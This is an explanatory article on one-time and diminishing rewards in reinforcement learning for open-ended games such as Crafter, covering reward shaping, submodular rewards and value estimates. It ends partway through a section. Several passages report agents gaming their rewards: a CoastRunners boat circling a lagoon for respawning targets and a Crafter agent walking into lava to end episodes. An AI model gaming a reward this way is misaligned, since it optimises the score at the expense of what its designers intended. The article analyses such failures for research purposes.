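# One-time and diminishing rewards in open-ended game training

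## What a one-time reward is

A one-time reward is a reward that a learning program receives the first time it causes a certain event, such as collecting wood or defeating a monster, and does not receive again until a stated period has ended. Researchers use such rewards mainly to train programs in open-ended games, of which Minecraft is the best known. They want a program that can do many things, and a program that earns the same reward for every repetition may keep repeating one easy, high-reward task and do little else. A diminishing reward is a milder version that shrinks with each repetition instead of stopping after the first.

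### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

One-time and diminishing rewards are both used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the game, such as an image of the screen, and picks an *action*, such as stepping left or hitting whatever is in front of it. It picks according to its *policy*, which assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. A neural network usually computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network. An *episode* is one playthrough, from the start of a world to death or the time limit.

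After each action the game returns a number, the *reward*, which may be positive, negative or, most of the time in the games at issue, zero. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Because the agent is trained to maximise its return rather than only its next reward, it can learn to take many unrewarded actions, provided that a reward comes later.

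How much later depends on the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) uses γ = 0.95, which reduces the same reward to about 0.006. The *value* of a situation is the discounted return the agent can expect from that point on. Many algorithms train a second network to estimate it.

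### Open-ended games and lists of achievements

An open-ended game has no single goal whose completion ends it. A Minecraft player can dig, farm, build or fight, in any order and for as long as they like. This freedom is a large part of the game's appeal to researchers, but it also means they have to decide what to reward. That decision is easier in chess, which has a winner, and in most arcade games, which keep a score.

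*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) argues against testing agents on one narrow task per game, such as finding a diamond. Such a benchmark measures only a small part of what an agent can do, so a researcher interested in general ability has to train agents from scratch in many games, which is expensive. Rewarding only a distant goal also gives no credit for partial progress. An agent that has never found a diamond scores zero whether it spent the episode walking in circles or stopped one tool short. None of the agents that Hafner trained learned to collect diamonds, so they would have learned nothing from a reward for diamonds alone.

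Hafner's alternative was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with a list of 22 *achievements*. An *accomplishment* is any event that a reward scheme counts, and an achievement is an accomplishment on a fixed list that the designers of a game or benchmark wrote in advance. Crafter's achievements range from easy to very hard, so scores can differ among weak agents as well as among strong ones. Some achievements are independent of each other and test how widely an agent explores, while those that build on earlier ones test how far it can progress.

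Someone still chooses what goes on a list of this kind. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which uses a modified Crafter, describes the achievements as marking all the meaningful changes that a player controls. That seems too strong, because an agent that Hafner trained for 50 million steps dug tunnels, bridged lakes and walled itself into caves at night, none of which are on the list.

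### The rules of Crafter

Every episode of Crafter takes place in a new, randomly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only four cells to either side and three up and down, plus a display of its inventory. It has 17 actions: four moves, "do" (chop, mine, drink, eat, strike), sleeping, doing nothing, and one action for each object it can place or tool it can make. Trying to place or make something without the required materials has no effect.

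The player starts with nine points each of health, food, water and energy. Food, water and energy run down over time, and health begins to fall once any of them reaches zero. Zombies and skeletons also reduce health. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

The 22 achievements are:

- collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling and a drink of water
- making a pickaxe and a sword, each in wood, stone and iron
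- placing a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant
- eating a cow and eating a ripe plant
- defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton
- waking up after sleep

Many one-time rewards have prerequisites. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. Collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe, and collecting stone requires a wooden one.

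The agent receives +1 the first time it unlocks an achievement in an episode, and nothing for repeating it. It also receives +0.1 for every health point it regains and −0.1 for every point it loses. Moon and colleagues define the achievement reward using a row b of 22 binary digits, one per achievement, all 0 when the episode starts. When the agent completes achievement *i*, it receives 1 if b[*i*] = 0, and b[*i*] then becomes 1. If b[*i*] is already 1, it receives 0.

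The maximum from achievements is therefore 22 per episode. Health changes the total very little, because it starts at its maximum of nine, so the rewards for gains and losses over an episode add up to between −0.9 and 0. Rounding the undiscounted return up to a whole number therefore gives the number of achievements. Researchers still use these rules. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which presents a set of tools for building agents in the game, takes 22 as the full return and compares Crafter's role to that of MNIST, an image dataset that computer vision researchers use to test ideas quickly before scaling up.

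### The opening of an episode

The table below follows a made-up but typical opening. The materials each item requires come from the game's source code, which Hafner (2021) published with the paper.

| Event | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Collects a first piece of wood | +1 | 1.0 |
| Collects four more pieces | 0 | 1.0 |
| Places a table (uses two pieces of wood) | +1 | 2.0 |
| Makes a wood pickaxe (uses one) | +1 | 3.0 |
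| Makes a wood sword (uses one) | +1 | 4.0 |
| Pulls a sapling out of the grass | +1 | 5.0 |
| Plants the sapling | +1 | 6.0 |
| Drinks from a lake | +1 | 7.0 |
| Drinks three more times | 0 | 7.0 |
| Loses two health points to a zombie | −0.2 | 6.8 |
| Defeats the zombie | +1 | 7.8 |
| Regains the two health points | +0.2 | 8.0 |
| Mines a first stone | +1 | 9.0 |
| Makes a stone pickaxe (uses the last piece of wood and the stone) | +1 | 10.0 |

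In the second row, the agent gets no reward for collecting four pieces of wood, but it needs them to make its tools. Repeating an action can still be useful after the rule removes its reward, so an agent that maximises its return has a reason to gather more wood as long as some achievement it has not yet been rewarded for requires it. It also has a reason to drink water again, because water keeps it alive long enough to reach the remaining achievements.

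Some one-time rewards also depend on chance or take a long time to reach. A "do" on grass has a one in ten chance of yielding a sapling, so this reward takes about ten attempts on average. The agent may get one more reward from the planted sapling by eating its ripe fruit, but that takes many hundreds of steps, and the agent has to protect the plant in the meantime.

### Four ways to pay for repetition

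Crafter's rule for achievements is one of several that a designer might choose. Suppose that the first occurrence of some accomplishment pays 1. The first five occurrences then earn the following:

| Payment rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Capped at a quantity (three) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Halved each time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1.9375 |
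| One-time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gap widens as the agent continues, because only the repeating rule lets the total reward grow without limit. After a hundred repetitions, the total is 100 under the repeating rule, 3 under the capped rule, just under 2 under the halving rule and 1 under the one-time rule.

A cap suits things that a player needs several of. In the opening above, the agent used five pieces of wood, and a cap of five would have rewarded all of them. Halving the reward each time never brings it to zero, but the fifth occurrence earns only about 0.06, which is less than Crafter gives for a single point of health. The one-time rule is a cap of one, and it is also the extreme case of a diminishing reward, because the reward drops to zero after the first occurrence.

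Crafter mixes these rules. Its health reward repeats, giving the agent 0.1 for every health point it regains. Naderi and colleagues point out that the agent cannot gain by hurting itself and recovering, because the penalty for losing a point comes before the reward for regaining it, and discounting makes the later reward slightly smaller than the penalty.

### Once per episode

A one-time reward needs a *scope*, the period over which the scheme counts something as already done. In Crafter the scope is the episode. The source code keeps a set of unlocked achievements and empties it whenever a new world begins, so an agent that collected wood in the last episode earns the full point for wood again in the next one. An agent may thus collect the "one-time" reward for wood thousands of times during training. Other schemes count over all of training, or over a population of agents.

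In the usual set-up, this rule gives an agent no reason to die early. A new episode makes all the rewards available again, but the return includes only rewards earned before death.

Under this rule, most of an episode's reward comes early. Naderi and colleagues trained an agent for 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter. In their example episode, the agent had nearly everything except the diamond by step 300. By then the network's value estimate had fallen to almost zero, and it rose again briefly when the agent found a diamond at step 610.

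Of 10,000 test episodes, 69% ended with the agent walking into lava. In almost all of these, its food, water or energy was down to two points or fewer, so it would probably have lost health soon, and lava in this version ends the episode without any negative reward. Even when the agent had not found a diamond, and so could still earn at least one full point, 64% of episodes ended this way. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared, and the agent collected diamonds and ate ripe plants more often.

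These results call for some caution because each of the two agents came from a single training run, and the exit without a penalty seems to be a quirk of the reimplementation. In Hafner's original, falling into lava takes health to zero, which under the reward rule should subtract up to 0.9. Still, with the one-time reward, the agent unlocked nearly the whole list, as the designer intended, but also behaved in a way nobody wanted. The case leaves open whether rewarding each achievement only once makes agents learn a wider range of skills than they otherwise would, and what goes wrong when it doesn't or when an agent finds an easier way to satisfy the rule.

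## Why paying once favours breadth

An agent that maximises its return has a reason to learn a second skill only if it could not get more reward by spending that time on something else. When rewards repeat, the agent can always go back to whatever gives the most reward. When each accomplishment is rewarded only once, the agent has to achieve something new to increase its return. If every accomplishment is worth 1, the return equals the number of different accomplishments in the episode.

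### A worked example

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the reward scheme counts three accomplishments. Collecting a piece of wood takes 10 steps, making a table takes 100 and collecting iron takes 400. Each pays 1 the first time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that none of them requires the others and that the agent does not discount later rewards. Three possible plans then earn the following:

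| Plan for 1,000 steps | Repeating | Halved each time | One-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood only (100 pieces) | 100 | just under 2 | 1 |
| Wood, a table and iron once each, then more wood (50 pieces in all) | 52 | just under 4 | 3 |
| Ten pieces of wood, five tables, one iron | 16 | 4.94 | 3 |

Collecting wood, making a table and mining iron once each takes 510 steps and earns 3 points under the repeating rule. The agent can collect another 49 pieces of wood in the remaining 490 steps, for a total of 52 points. It would have earned 100 points by collecting only wood for all 1,000 steps, so making a table and mining iron lowers its score by 48. More training does not help, because a better-trained agent spends less time on anything but wood.

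The agent's choice depends on reward per step, which is 0.1 for wood, 0.01 for a table and 0.0025 for iron. Giving larger rewards for harder accomplishments mostly changes which one the agent repeats. If the reward for iron were 50, iron would yield 0.125 per step, slightly more than wood. The best plan would then be to collect iron twice and spend the remaining 200 steps on wood, for a return of 120, still without making a table. The agent would have no favourite only if the designer made each reward exactly proportional to the time required, and even then it would gain nothing by being versatile.

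A repeating reward still requires several skills if it is for something with many prerequisites. An agent that earned a point for every diamond in Crafter would have to learn all the steps to making an iron pickaxe. It would have no reason to learn unrelated skills, such as growing a plant, unless it needed the food.

Halving the reward changes the agent's preferences gradually. After four pieces of wood, the next piece earns 0.0625 for 10 steps of work, or about 0.006 per step, and a first table earns more per step. After six pieces, the next one earns less than 0.002 per step, so iron is better too. The last row of the table shows the best plan under this rule. It includes all three accomplishments, but also five tables, since the second and third table still earn something. Under the one-time rule, the extra tables earn nothing. The agent reaches the maximum return of 3 after 510 steps,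 and what it does in the other 490 doesn't affect its return.

### The boat that went in circles

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of what repetition can do, in which OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. A human player would see the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go together with racing well.

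The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

This is the wood-only plan in a different setting. The lagoon's three targets kept reappearing, so the boat could collect their rewards repeatedly, and it earned more per unit of time there than anywhere else. If each target had given a reward only once per race, the boat could have collected three rewards in the lagoon and would then have had to move on to find more. This would not have fixed the problem completely, because one-time target rewards favour a boat that visits every target rather than one that finishes first. OpenAI proposed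 other remedies: learning from human demonstrations, having people evaluate episodes, and training on many similar games so that the agent would learn what a race is usually about.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give an example with the same structure, in which a soccer robot gets a reward for scoring goals and, as a hint, another for getting the ball. The rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

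### Rewards that cancel out around a loop

The soccer robot's hint is a case of *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help an agent learn a task faster. Researchers had a cure for loops of this kind long before CoastRunners, and it differs from the one-time reward in an instructive way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts with a *potential* Φ, a number that the designer assigns to every state of the game, for example higher numbers for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

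F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a higher potential pays, and moving back costs.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short road. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again earns 1 in total. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle can repeat this forever and earn more than 100 without arriving. Klassen also quotes a similar result from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

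With a potential that rises by 3 at each point along the road, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back costs 4. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. The same holds for a loop of any length. Going from A to B to C and back to A without discounting earns

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

With discounting, the extra rewards over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the state in which the agent starts. As n grows, the first term goes to zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, can make the agent prefer a worse policy unless one assumes more about the game.

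Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the targets in CoastRunners were a shaping reward that was not potential-based, and so changed the best policy from racing to circling. This explanation fits the benchmark's intended goal better than the game itself, because OpenAI describes the targets as the whole score, with no separate reward for racing that they could distort.

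A one-time reward is close to potential-based shaping, except that the agent keeps the reward. If the potential is the number of different accomplishments so far in the episode, shaping without discounting gives 1 for each new accomplishment and 0 for a repetition, just as Crafter does. But the theorem holds only if the potential at the end of the episode does not depend on what the agent has done, so the potential returns to zero and the last step subtracts all the shaping reward given so far. With discounting, shaping instead takes the reward back gradually, through a small penalty on every later step for each accomplishment. A one-time reward is never taken back, so it can make a broad policy better than a narrow one, which potential-based shaping never can.

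Shaping can still lead an agent through a series of subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, as Klassen presents it, an agent on a grid must pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rises by t/5 with each flag, where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The task already requires all four flags, so this bonus, though it resembles a one-time reward, only helps the agent learn to collect them sooner. If the original reward were for wood alone, potential-based shaping would only help the agent learn to collect wood sooner.

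### The mathematics of diminishing returns

One-time and diminishing rewards share a property that mathematicians call *submodularity*. Let F be a function that assigns a total reward to any set of events. F is submodular if, for every set A that lies inside a larger set B and every event v outside B,

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

Each side is the *marginal gain* of v, the amount v adds to the total. The inequality means that an event adds at least as much to a short history as to a longer one that contains it. If the two sides are always equal, the reward is *additive*, which is the repeating case. F is *monotone* if adding an event never lowers the total.

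Counting different accomplishments satisfies the definition. Suppose v is the event of collecting wood at step 300. Its marginal gain is 1 if the history contains no wood yet and 0 otherwise. If the longer history B contains no wood, then neither does A, which is part of B, so both gains are 1. If B does contain wood, the gain for B is 0, and the gain for A cannot be smaller. The same reasoning covers rewards that are capped or that halve with each repetition, because each occurrence adds no more reward than the one before.

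The definition of submodularity concerns only the rewards, not what the agent can do. In practice, one accomplishment can make another much easier, as when a wood pickaxe lets the agent collect stone. This does not violate submodularity, because the reward for the first stone is 1 whether or not the agent made a pickaxe beforehand. The dependence comes from the rules of the game, and it greatly affects how hard it is to find a good policy.

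### How hard it is to find the best policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the current state and action. For a small game with known rules, a computer can therefore calculate the best policy efficiently by working backwards from the end of the episode. A submodular reward breaks this method because the value of an event depends on what the agent has already done. Adding the history to the state restores the method but greatly increases the number of states. Even a record of only which of Crafter's 22 achievements are complete has 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible values for each situation in the world.

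Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no clever method gets around this in general. Write OPT for the highest achievable return. For any δ > 0, no algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem can guarantee a return of at least

OPT / (log OPT)^(1−δ)

on every problem with a monotone submodular reward. This rules out a guarantee of any fixed fraction of the best return, such as half or a hundredth. It holds even if the game involves no chance at all. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that randomised algorithms cannot solve all the problems in the class NP in little more than polynomial time.

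The result rests on the *submodular orienteering* problem, which is to find a walk of limited length through a network that collects as much submodular reward as possible. The problem remains difficult even with a plain one-time reward. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (Anand, Banerjee and Ali, 2025) gives a version of the proof in which the points of the network belong to groups, and the walk earns 1 for each group it visits at least once. This is a one-time reward if each group stands for an accomplishment.

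The theorem matters less for a game like Crafter than for schemes that count thousands of different things, or for maps where the accomplishments lie far apart and the agent has to choose between routes. It describes the worst case and how the loss grows with the size of the problem. Crafter has 22 achievements, and the natural logarithm of 22 is only about 3. The designers also arranged the achievements so that simple ones lead to harder ones.

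### SubPO and its guarantees

Prajapat and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, *submodular policy optimization* or SubPO. It belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust the neural network directly so that actions with good consequences become more probable. SubPO works as follows:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. After each step, the algorithm calculates the marginal gain, meaning the difference between the total reward with and without the state just reached.
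3. For every action, it adds up the marginal gains that came afterwards and subtracts a baseline, typically an estimate of what the agent would have earned anyway.
4. It changes the network so that actions with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely, and then starts again.

In symbols, the direction of the change is the average over episodes of

Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · ( Σ_{j≥i} F(sⱼ₊₁ | τ₀:ⱼ) − b ),

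where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the action taken at step i, F(sⱼ₊₁ | τ₀:ⱼ) is the marginal gain of the next state given the history up to step j, and b is the baseline. Prajapat and colleagues describe the method as greedy, but an action receives credit for all later gains and not just the next one. Collecting a second piece of wood can therefore become more likely if a table follows.

Because Crafter's rewards are one-time, the reward at each step is exactly the marginal gain, so an ordinary policy gradient agent in Crafter already does what SubPO prescribes. For such games, the SubPO paper's contribution is its analysis, which relies on restrictive assumptions.

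One guarantee applies to games in which every state has an action that leads to it from anywhere, with the same small chance of ending up somewhere else. If the policy depends only on the time step, a suitable variant of the algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best return in these games, and any standard gradient method that converges achieves at least half. For Minecraft to qualify, a player would need to be able to get iron with a single action, as readily as wood. The guarantee does not cover games in which players must meet prerequisites or travel any distance.

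The other guarantee allows any game small enough for the policy to list a separate set of probabilities for each state, but it restricts the reward. It uses the *curvature* c, the largest fraction of its initial value that an event can lose because of other events. An additive reward has c = 0. If c lies strictly between 0 and 1, SubPO achieves at least a fraction 1 − c of the best return. A one-time reward loses its whole value after the first occurrence, so c = 1 and the guaranteed fraction is zero. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, confirm this for drones that earn a reward only the first time they observe each road.

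Giving a smaller reward for repetition, rather than none, improves the guarantee but weakens the incentive to try different things. Suppose that every repetition in the worked example earned half a point. The curvature would be 0.5, and the agent would be guaranteed at least half the best return. But collecting only wood would now earn 50.5, against 27.5 for the plan that does all three things once and then returns to wood, so an agent could meet the guarantee while only repeating itself.

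The paper's experiments are more encouraging than its theorems. Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with the same method under a repeating reward, which gave the full reward for a place on every visit. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests, the drone with the repeating reward stayed over an area with many nests, while the SubPO drone covered the region. In a test that rewarded a four-legged robot for covering ground, the robot stood still under the repeating reward and explored under SubPO. In a racing simulation, the car with the repeating reward got stuck near the start. The car rewarded only for newly seen parts of the track learned to drive around all 13 turns, unlike the agent in CoastRunners.

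These results confirm the incentive argument, but they are not a demanding test of it. Under the repeating reward, an agent could earn the maximum by standing still, so one that did had learned its task correctly. The tasks also reward covering ground or collecting fruit on a grid, rather than accomplishments that build on each other. In some tasks, an agent that could act on its history did better than one that saw only its current position, because it could tell what it had already done.

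### Theory since 2025

Anand and colleagues later tried to reduce the computation that SubPO needs. After each episode, their algorithm compares the states that the agent visited and discards those that add little to the ones it keeps, removing about 65% of the remaining states in each round. It then updates the policy using only the reduced set. They report higher rewards than the earlier methods on standard test environments.

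*Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* (Rohwedder and Zenklusen, 2026) made the largest advance on the general problem. Without extra assumptions about the reward, the best earlier method could fall short of the optimum by a factor proportional to H, the number of steps in an episode. The new method reduces this to a factor proportional to log H, and each decision depends on only about log H selected moments from the past. For an episode of 10,000 steps, the factor falls from the thousands to around ten, ignoring the constants in both bounds.

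Earlier methods of the same mathematical type could already maximise the number of different colours on a path, which amounts to counting accomplishments. But they planned the middle of the path before the beginning, which an agent in a game of chance cannot do because it does not yet know where it will be. Rohwedder and Zenklusen's method bases each decision only on the past. It still requires the probability of every outcome of every action, and its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so it cannot replace training an agent in Minecraft. A faster version has a weaker bound.

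*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents whose contributions overlap, such as several drones watching the same area. If the rules of the game are known, choosing the agents' policies one after another guarantees at least half the best joint return. In this setting, rewards diminish across the team at any one moment, not over time.

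Zolfimoselo and colleagues cover both kinds of overlap. In their traffic example, a road pays nothing just after a drone observes it, and its reward recovers as the information becomes outdated. Their guarantee depends on how much visits from more than m steps ago can still reduce a reward. If the reward recovers quickly, old visits hardly matter and the guarantee approaches one half. If the reward never recovers, which is the one-time case, the guarantee again falls to zero for any memory shorter than the episode. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, describes another method, in which De Santi and colleagues replace the problem with a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. Its guarantees also depend on curvature. For one-time rewards in games with prerequisites, theory provides either very weak guarantees or methods that are too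 slow to use, so the case for these rewards depends on the incentive argument and on experiments.

### What the incentive argument assumes

A broad policy earns more than a narrow one, but only for accomplishments on the designer's list. In the worked example, the agent has nothing left to gain after 510 steps, so it has no reason to build a shelter or explore a cave unless these are listed. A long list can still be narrow. If it counted ten kinds of wood separately, the agent could earn ten points with essentially one skill.

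The episode must also be long enough for the agent to do all three things. If it lasts 500 steps instead of 1,000, the agent's best return is 2, which it can get from wood and a table or from wood and iron. The reward does not favour the harder pair, and if later rewards count for less, it favours the easier one. When every accomplishment earns the same reward, quick ones earn more per step. In the 400 steps that iron takes, an agent could complete 40 different accomplishments that take 10 steps each.

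A high return also doesn't always mean a reliable set of skills. With one-time rewards, the expected return is the sum of the success rates, where a success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes a given achievement. An agent that completes the same 11 of Crafter's 22 achievements in every episode and never the others has an expected return of 11. An agent that completes each of the 22 in half of its episodes has the same expected return, although most people would call it broader and the first agent more dependable.

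Finally, the agent has to reach an accomplishment before the reward for it can have any effect. A policy gradient method learns from the episodes the agent has played, so if none of them contains iron, the reward for iron can't make the agent more likely to reach it. This is true of both one-time and repeating rewards. Suppose that reaching iron takes five stages and that an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of getting from each stage to the next. It would reach iron in about one episode in 100,000. But if every stage is rewarded, the agent can learn them in order, and once it has mastered one stage, it has a one in ten chance of reaching the next.

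## What the agent must remember

An agent that is rewarded only once for collecting wood should then move on to something else. To do so, it has to know that it has already received the reward, which the screen may not show. Suppose the agent stands in front of a tree with an empty inventory. If the episode has just begun, collecting wood earns 1. If the agent collected wood earlier and used it for a table that is now out of view, collecting wood earns 0, even though the screen looks the same.

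### The Markov property

Most reinforcement learning methods assume the *Markov property*, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. *Truncating Temporal Differences*, a paper on a standard learning algorithm, explains that the state therefore contains enough information for the agent to make the best decision. A Crafter agent already lacks some of this information because it sees only a small part of the map. But a one-time reward would break the Markov property even if the agent could see the whole world.

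*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a game that has two states, here called A and B. In A, the player chooses between an action that leads to B with probability 0.1 and one that leads there with probability 0.5. In B, the player can stay or go back to A. Only the first arrival in B earns a reward.

Before the first arrival, the player should take the action with the better odds. If the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value V of being in A satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V), which gives about 0.82. After the first arrival, the value of A is 0, so no single number can be correct for both cases.

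Adding one bit to the state, to record whether the player has already reached B, restores the Markov property. The two-state game then has four states, and only "in B for the first time" carries a reward. The best policy for the enlarged game is also the best for the original.

Zhou and Garg (2023), in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, write the general version as

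S* = S × 2^Γ,

where S is the set of original states, Γ is the set of achievements and 2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ. Each new state combines an original state with a list of what the agent has unlocked so far. Every achievement can double the number of states, so Crafter's 22 achievements multiply it by up to 2²², the 4.2 million mentioned earlier. The true factor is smaller because prerequisites rule out many combinations, such as an iron pickaxe without any wood. If 12 achievements had to come in one fixed order, 13 different records would be enough, instead of 4,096.

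This growth is a serious obstacle for methods that store a separate value for every state. A neural network can take the list as 22 extra inputs and apply what it learns in one combination to similar ones.

### Values when rewards shrink

Diminishing rewards cause the same difficulty. Learning algorithms usually estimate values with the *Bellman equation*, which says that the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, 2023) proves that no Bellman equation built only from the immediate reward and the value function works when rewards diminish. The next state's value is calculated as if all rewards were still at full size, although the agent has just reduced one of them.

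They studied rewards of the form

r_λ(s, t) = λ^n(s,t) · r(s),

where n(s, t) is the number of earlier visits to state s and λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives a repeating reward, λ = 0.5 gives the halving rule, and λ = 0 gives a one-time reward. Their solution is to calculate a separate quantity Φ(s, g) for every place g that might hold a reward. This is the expected discounted number of visits to g from s, with each repeat visit counting only λ times as much as the one before. It follows the rule

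- Φ(s, g) = 1 + γλ · E[Φ(s′, g)] if s is g,
- Φ(s, g) = γ · E[Φ(s′, g)] otherwise,

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what may happen. Multiplying each Φ(s, g) by the reward at g and adding up the results gives the value. In the two-state game, with λ = 0, this again gives 0.82 for A.

The calculation counts visits only from the present onward, so partway through an episode it must use the rewards that remain after earlier visits. The agent therefore still needs a record of those visits.

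Moskovitz and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent assumes the wrong λ. In a four-room maze, three places held rewards that halved with every visit. Agents that assumed too high a λ stayed too long at a reward, and those that assumed too low a λ left too early.

### Flags, inventories and recurrent networks

The most direct way to give an agent this record is to include it in the observation. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues did this in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), where they trained DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning algorithm, to find diamonds in Minecraft. The agent received a reward once per episode for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. Its observation included the largest quantity of each item it had held so far in the episode. If that number was above zero for logs, the agent had already received the reward for logs, even if it no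 longer had any.

Crafter provides no such flags. The game uses the row b of binary digits to calculate rewards, but the agent cannot see it. The inventory is a partial substitute. Pickaxes, swords and diamonds stay in it for the rest of the episode, so it records seven achievements. An iron pickaxe also implies six others, because an agent that has one must have collected wood, stone, coal and iron, and placed a table and a furnace. The other nine achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie or waking up, leave no lasting trace in the inventory.

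An agent can also carry its own memory. A *recurrent* network passes a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so that earlier events can influence later decisions. DreamerV3 has a hidden state in addition to the item record, and it learns to predict rewards from the hidden state and the current observation. Predicting a one-time reward accurately requires information about whether the agent has already received it. Training therefore favors hidden states that retain this information, though they may still lose it over thousands of steps.

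An explicit record of visited places can help an agent, but it isn't essential. In *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018), agents playing Atari games earned extra rewards for reaching new places within their current life, and their input included a grid of the places they had already visited. Agents without the grid did equally well in Seaquest. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with few rewards, they did worse than agents with the grid but better than agents trained without the extra rewards.

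### What one value network kept track of

Naderi and colleagues' agent had no memory, yet its value estimates fell as it used up the rewards in an episode. To find out how, the researchers took observations from real games, changed only one detail at a time, and compared the value estimates. Before each test, they decided which version should have the highest value if the network had learned the rules, then counted how often that version did.

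One test took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes. Adding wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one after another to an early scene also generally lowered the estimate. A pickaxe makes new rewards possible, but it also shows that the agent has already collected several others.

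The network also took account of what tools make possible:

| Version that should have the highest value | Moments tested | Share in which it did |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond in view and an iron pickaxe, rather than only one of them or neither | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron in view and a stone pickaxe, rather than only one of them or neither | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant, rather than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |

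In a similar test, the presence of water usually raised the estimate most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. A test with cows and hunger gave much the same result.

The inventory therefore affects these estimates both as a set of tools and as a record of progress, and these roles can conflict. Stone is so common that when it is in view, having a wood pickaxe typically lowers the estimate, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to mine it. The estimates also did not reflect some remaining opportunities. In 72% of cases, the estimate was negative just before the agent walked into lava, although many of those episodes still had an uncollected diamond.

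Naderi and colleagues conclude that the network contains an implicit model of the game world, but their tests support only the narrower claim that the network's estimates follow several of the game's rules. They did not test whether the network can predict what happens next. The tests in the table used moments just before the agent succeeded, when the reward was within reach. All the results come from one trained agent.

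### The learning signal from a mastered skill

Value estimates also affect how much an agent learns from each success. Naderi and colleagues used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. For each action, PPO estimates the *advantage*, which is the return that followed minus the return the value network predicted. As in SubPO, a positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, while an advantage of zero has no effect on this part of the update.

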